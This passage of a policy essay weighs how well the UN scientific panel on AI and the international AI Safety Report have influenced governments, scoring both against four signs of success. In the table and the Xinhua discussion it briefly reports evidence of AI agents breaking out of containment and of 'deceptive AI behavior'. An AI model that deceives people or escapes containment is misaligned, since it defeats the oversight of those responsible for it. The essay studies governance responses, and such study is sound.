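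Yet reporting incidents makes sense under all of the diagnoses. At the Council, Bengio wanted a shared mechanism for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted one and asked for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The United States and China then agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Sarewitz is right that the evidence could not settle who should govern AI, but it gave governments a narrow measure they could support for different reasons. Most of the credit belongs to the companies and investigators who disclosed the facts, which the Panel put in one document for governments with no investigators of their own.

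Pielke's advice would improve the next brief, which could compare containment standards, incident reporting, licensing, liability and no new rules. It would also make Bengio's campaigning less of a problem. He called for licensing two days after the Panel described a danger, so governments may assume that the Panel included the evidence to support licensing. They would have less reason to think so if the brief had already covered the four alternatives in the same way.

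### Four signs of success

The list below scores both bodies on the evidence up to early December 2026.

| Sign | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival governments cite the same finding** | No evidence, though both the United States and China advised on two editions | Weak: Chinese state media reported its findings, but no American official appears to have cited one |
| **Disputes move from facts to priorities** | No evidence | Slight: fewer people can deny that agents break out, but company disclosures did most of the work |
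| **Findings stand up later** | Good on trends and weak safeguards, poor on how much AI can do | Much the same, over a shorter period |
| **Countries without testing capacity use the findings** | No evidence of a changed decision | Strong demand, but no evidence of a changed decision |

If American and Chinese officials used the same figure from an assessment while negotiating with each other, that would be the sign of acceptance hardest to fake, especially if the figure embarrassed companies in both countries. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) is much weaker evidence. It repeated Bengio's warning about "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior", but a news agency that reprints a press release has not committed its government to anything.

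Disputes about priorities are a sign of progress only if the same people used to argue about the facts. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. This is a disagreement about priorities, but they had roughly the same one in 2025, before the Panel had any members. A better example of progress would be two governments that once disputed whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, but now accept the same estimate and argue only about which precautions are worth taking.

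On the third sign, findings deserve more credit if they could easily have turned out wrong. The Panel's statement that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions has held up, but it would have been hard to refute. A forecast that a certain test would become useless within a year would be easier to refute. Each annual report could open with the previous year's main findings, marked as still valid, out of date or wrong. This would take a few pages at most, but neither body appears to do it yet.

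The fourth sign, a changed decision, matters most to the countries that supported the Panel most strongly. For example, a health ministry might refuse to buy a medical chatbot until the seller had tested it in the country's main languages, citing the Panel's finding on languages. The ministry would not need a laboratory to do this. Such cases will become common only if the evidence fits the countries using it. At the India summit, Balaraman Ravindran, a Panel member from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, complained that the stories about AI's social effects all came from the West. Soumya Swaminathan, a former chief scientist of the World Health Organization, recalled that some of its pandemic advice had suited rich countries but not poor ones.

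Most decisions of this kind would never make the news, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence that they have not happened. The simplest way to find out would be for the co-chairs of the next Global Dialogue to ask every delegation to name one decision it had made differently because of either report, and to publish the answers. These would help governments decide whether to renew the Panel, and would be just as useful if many delegations named none.
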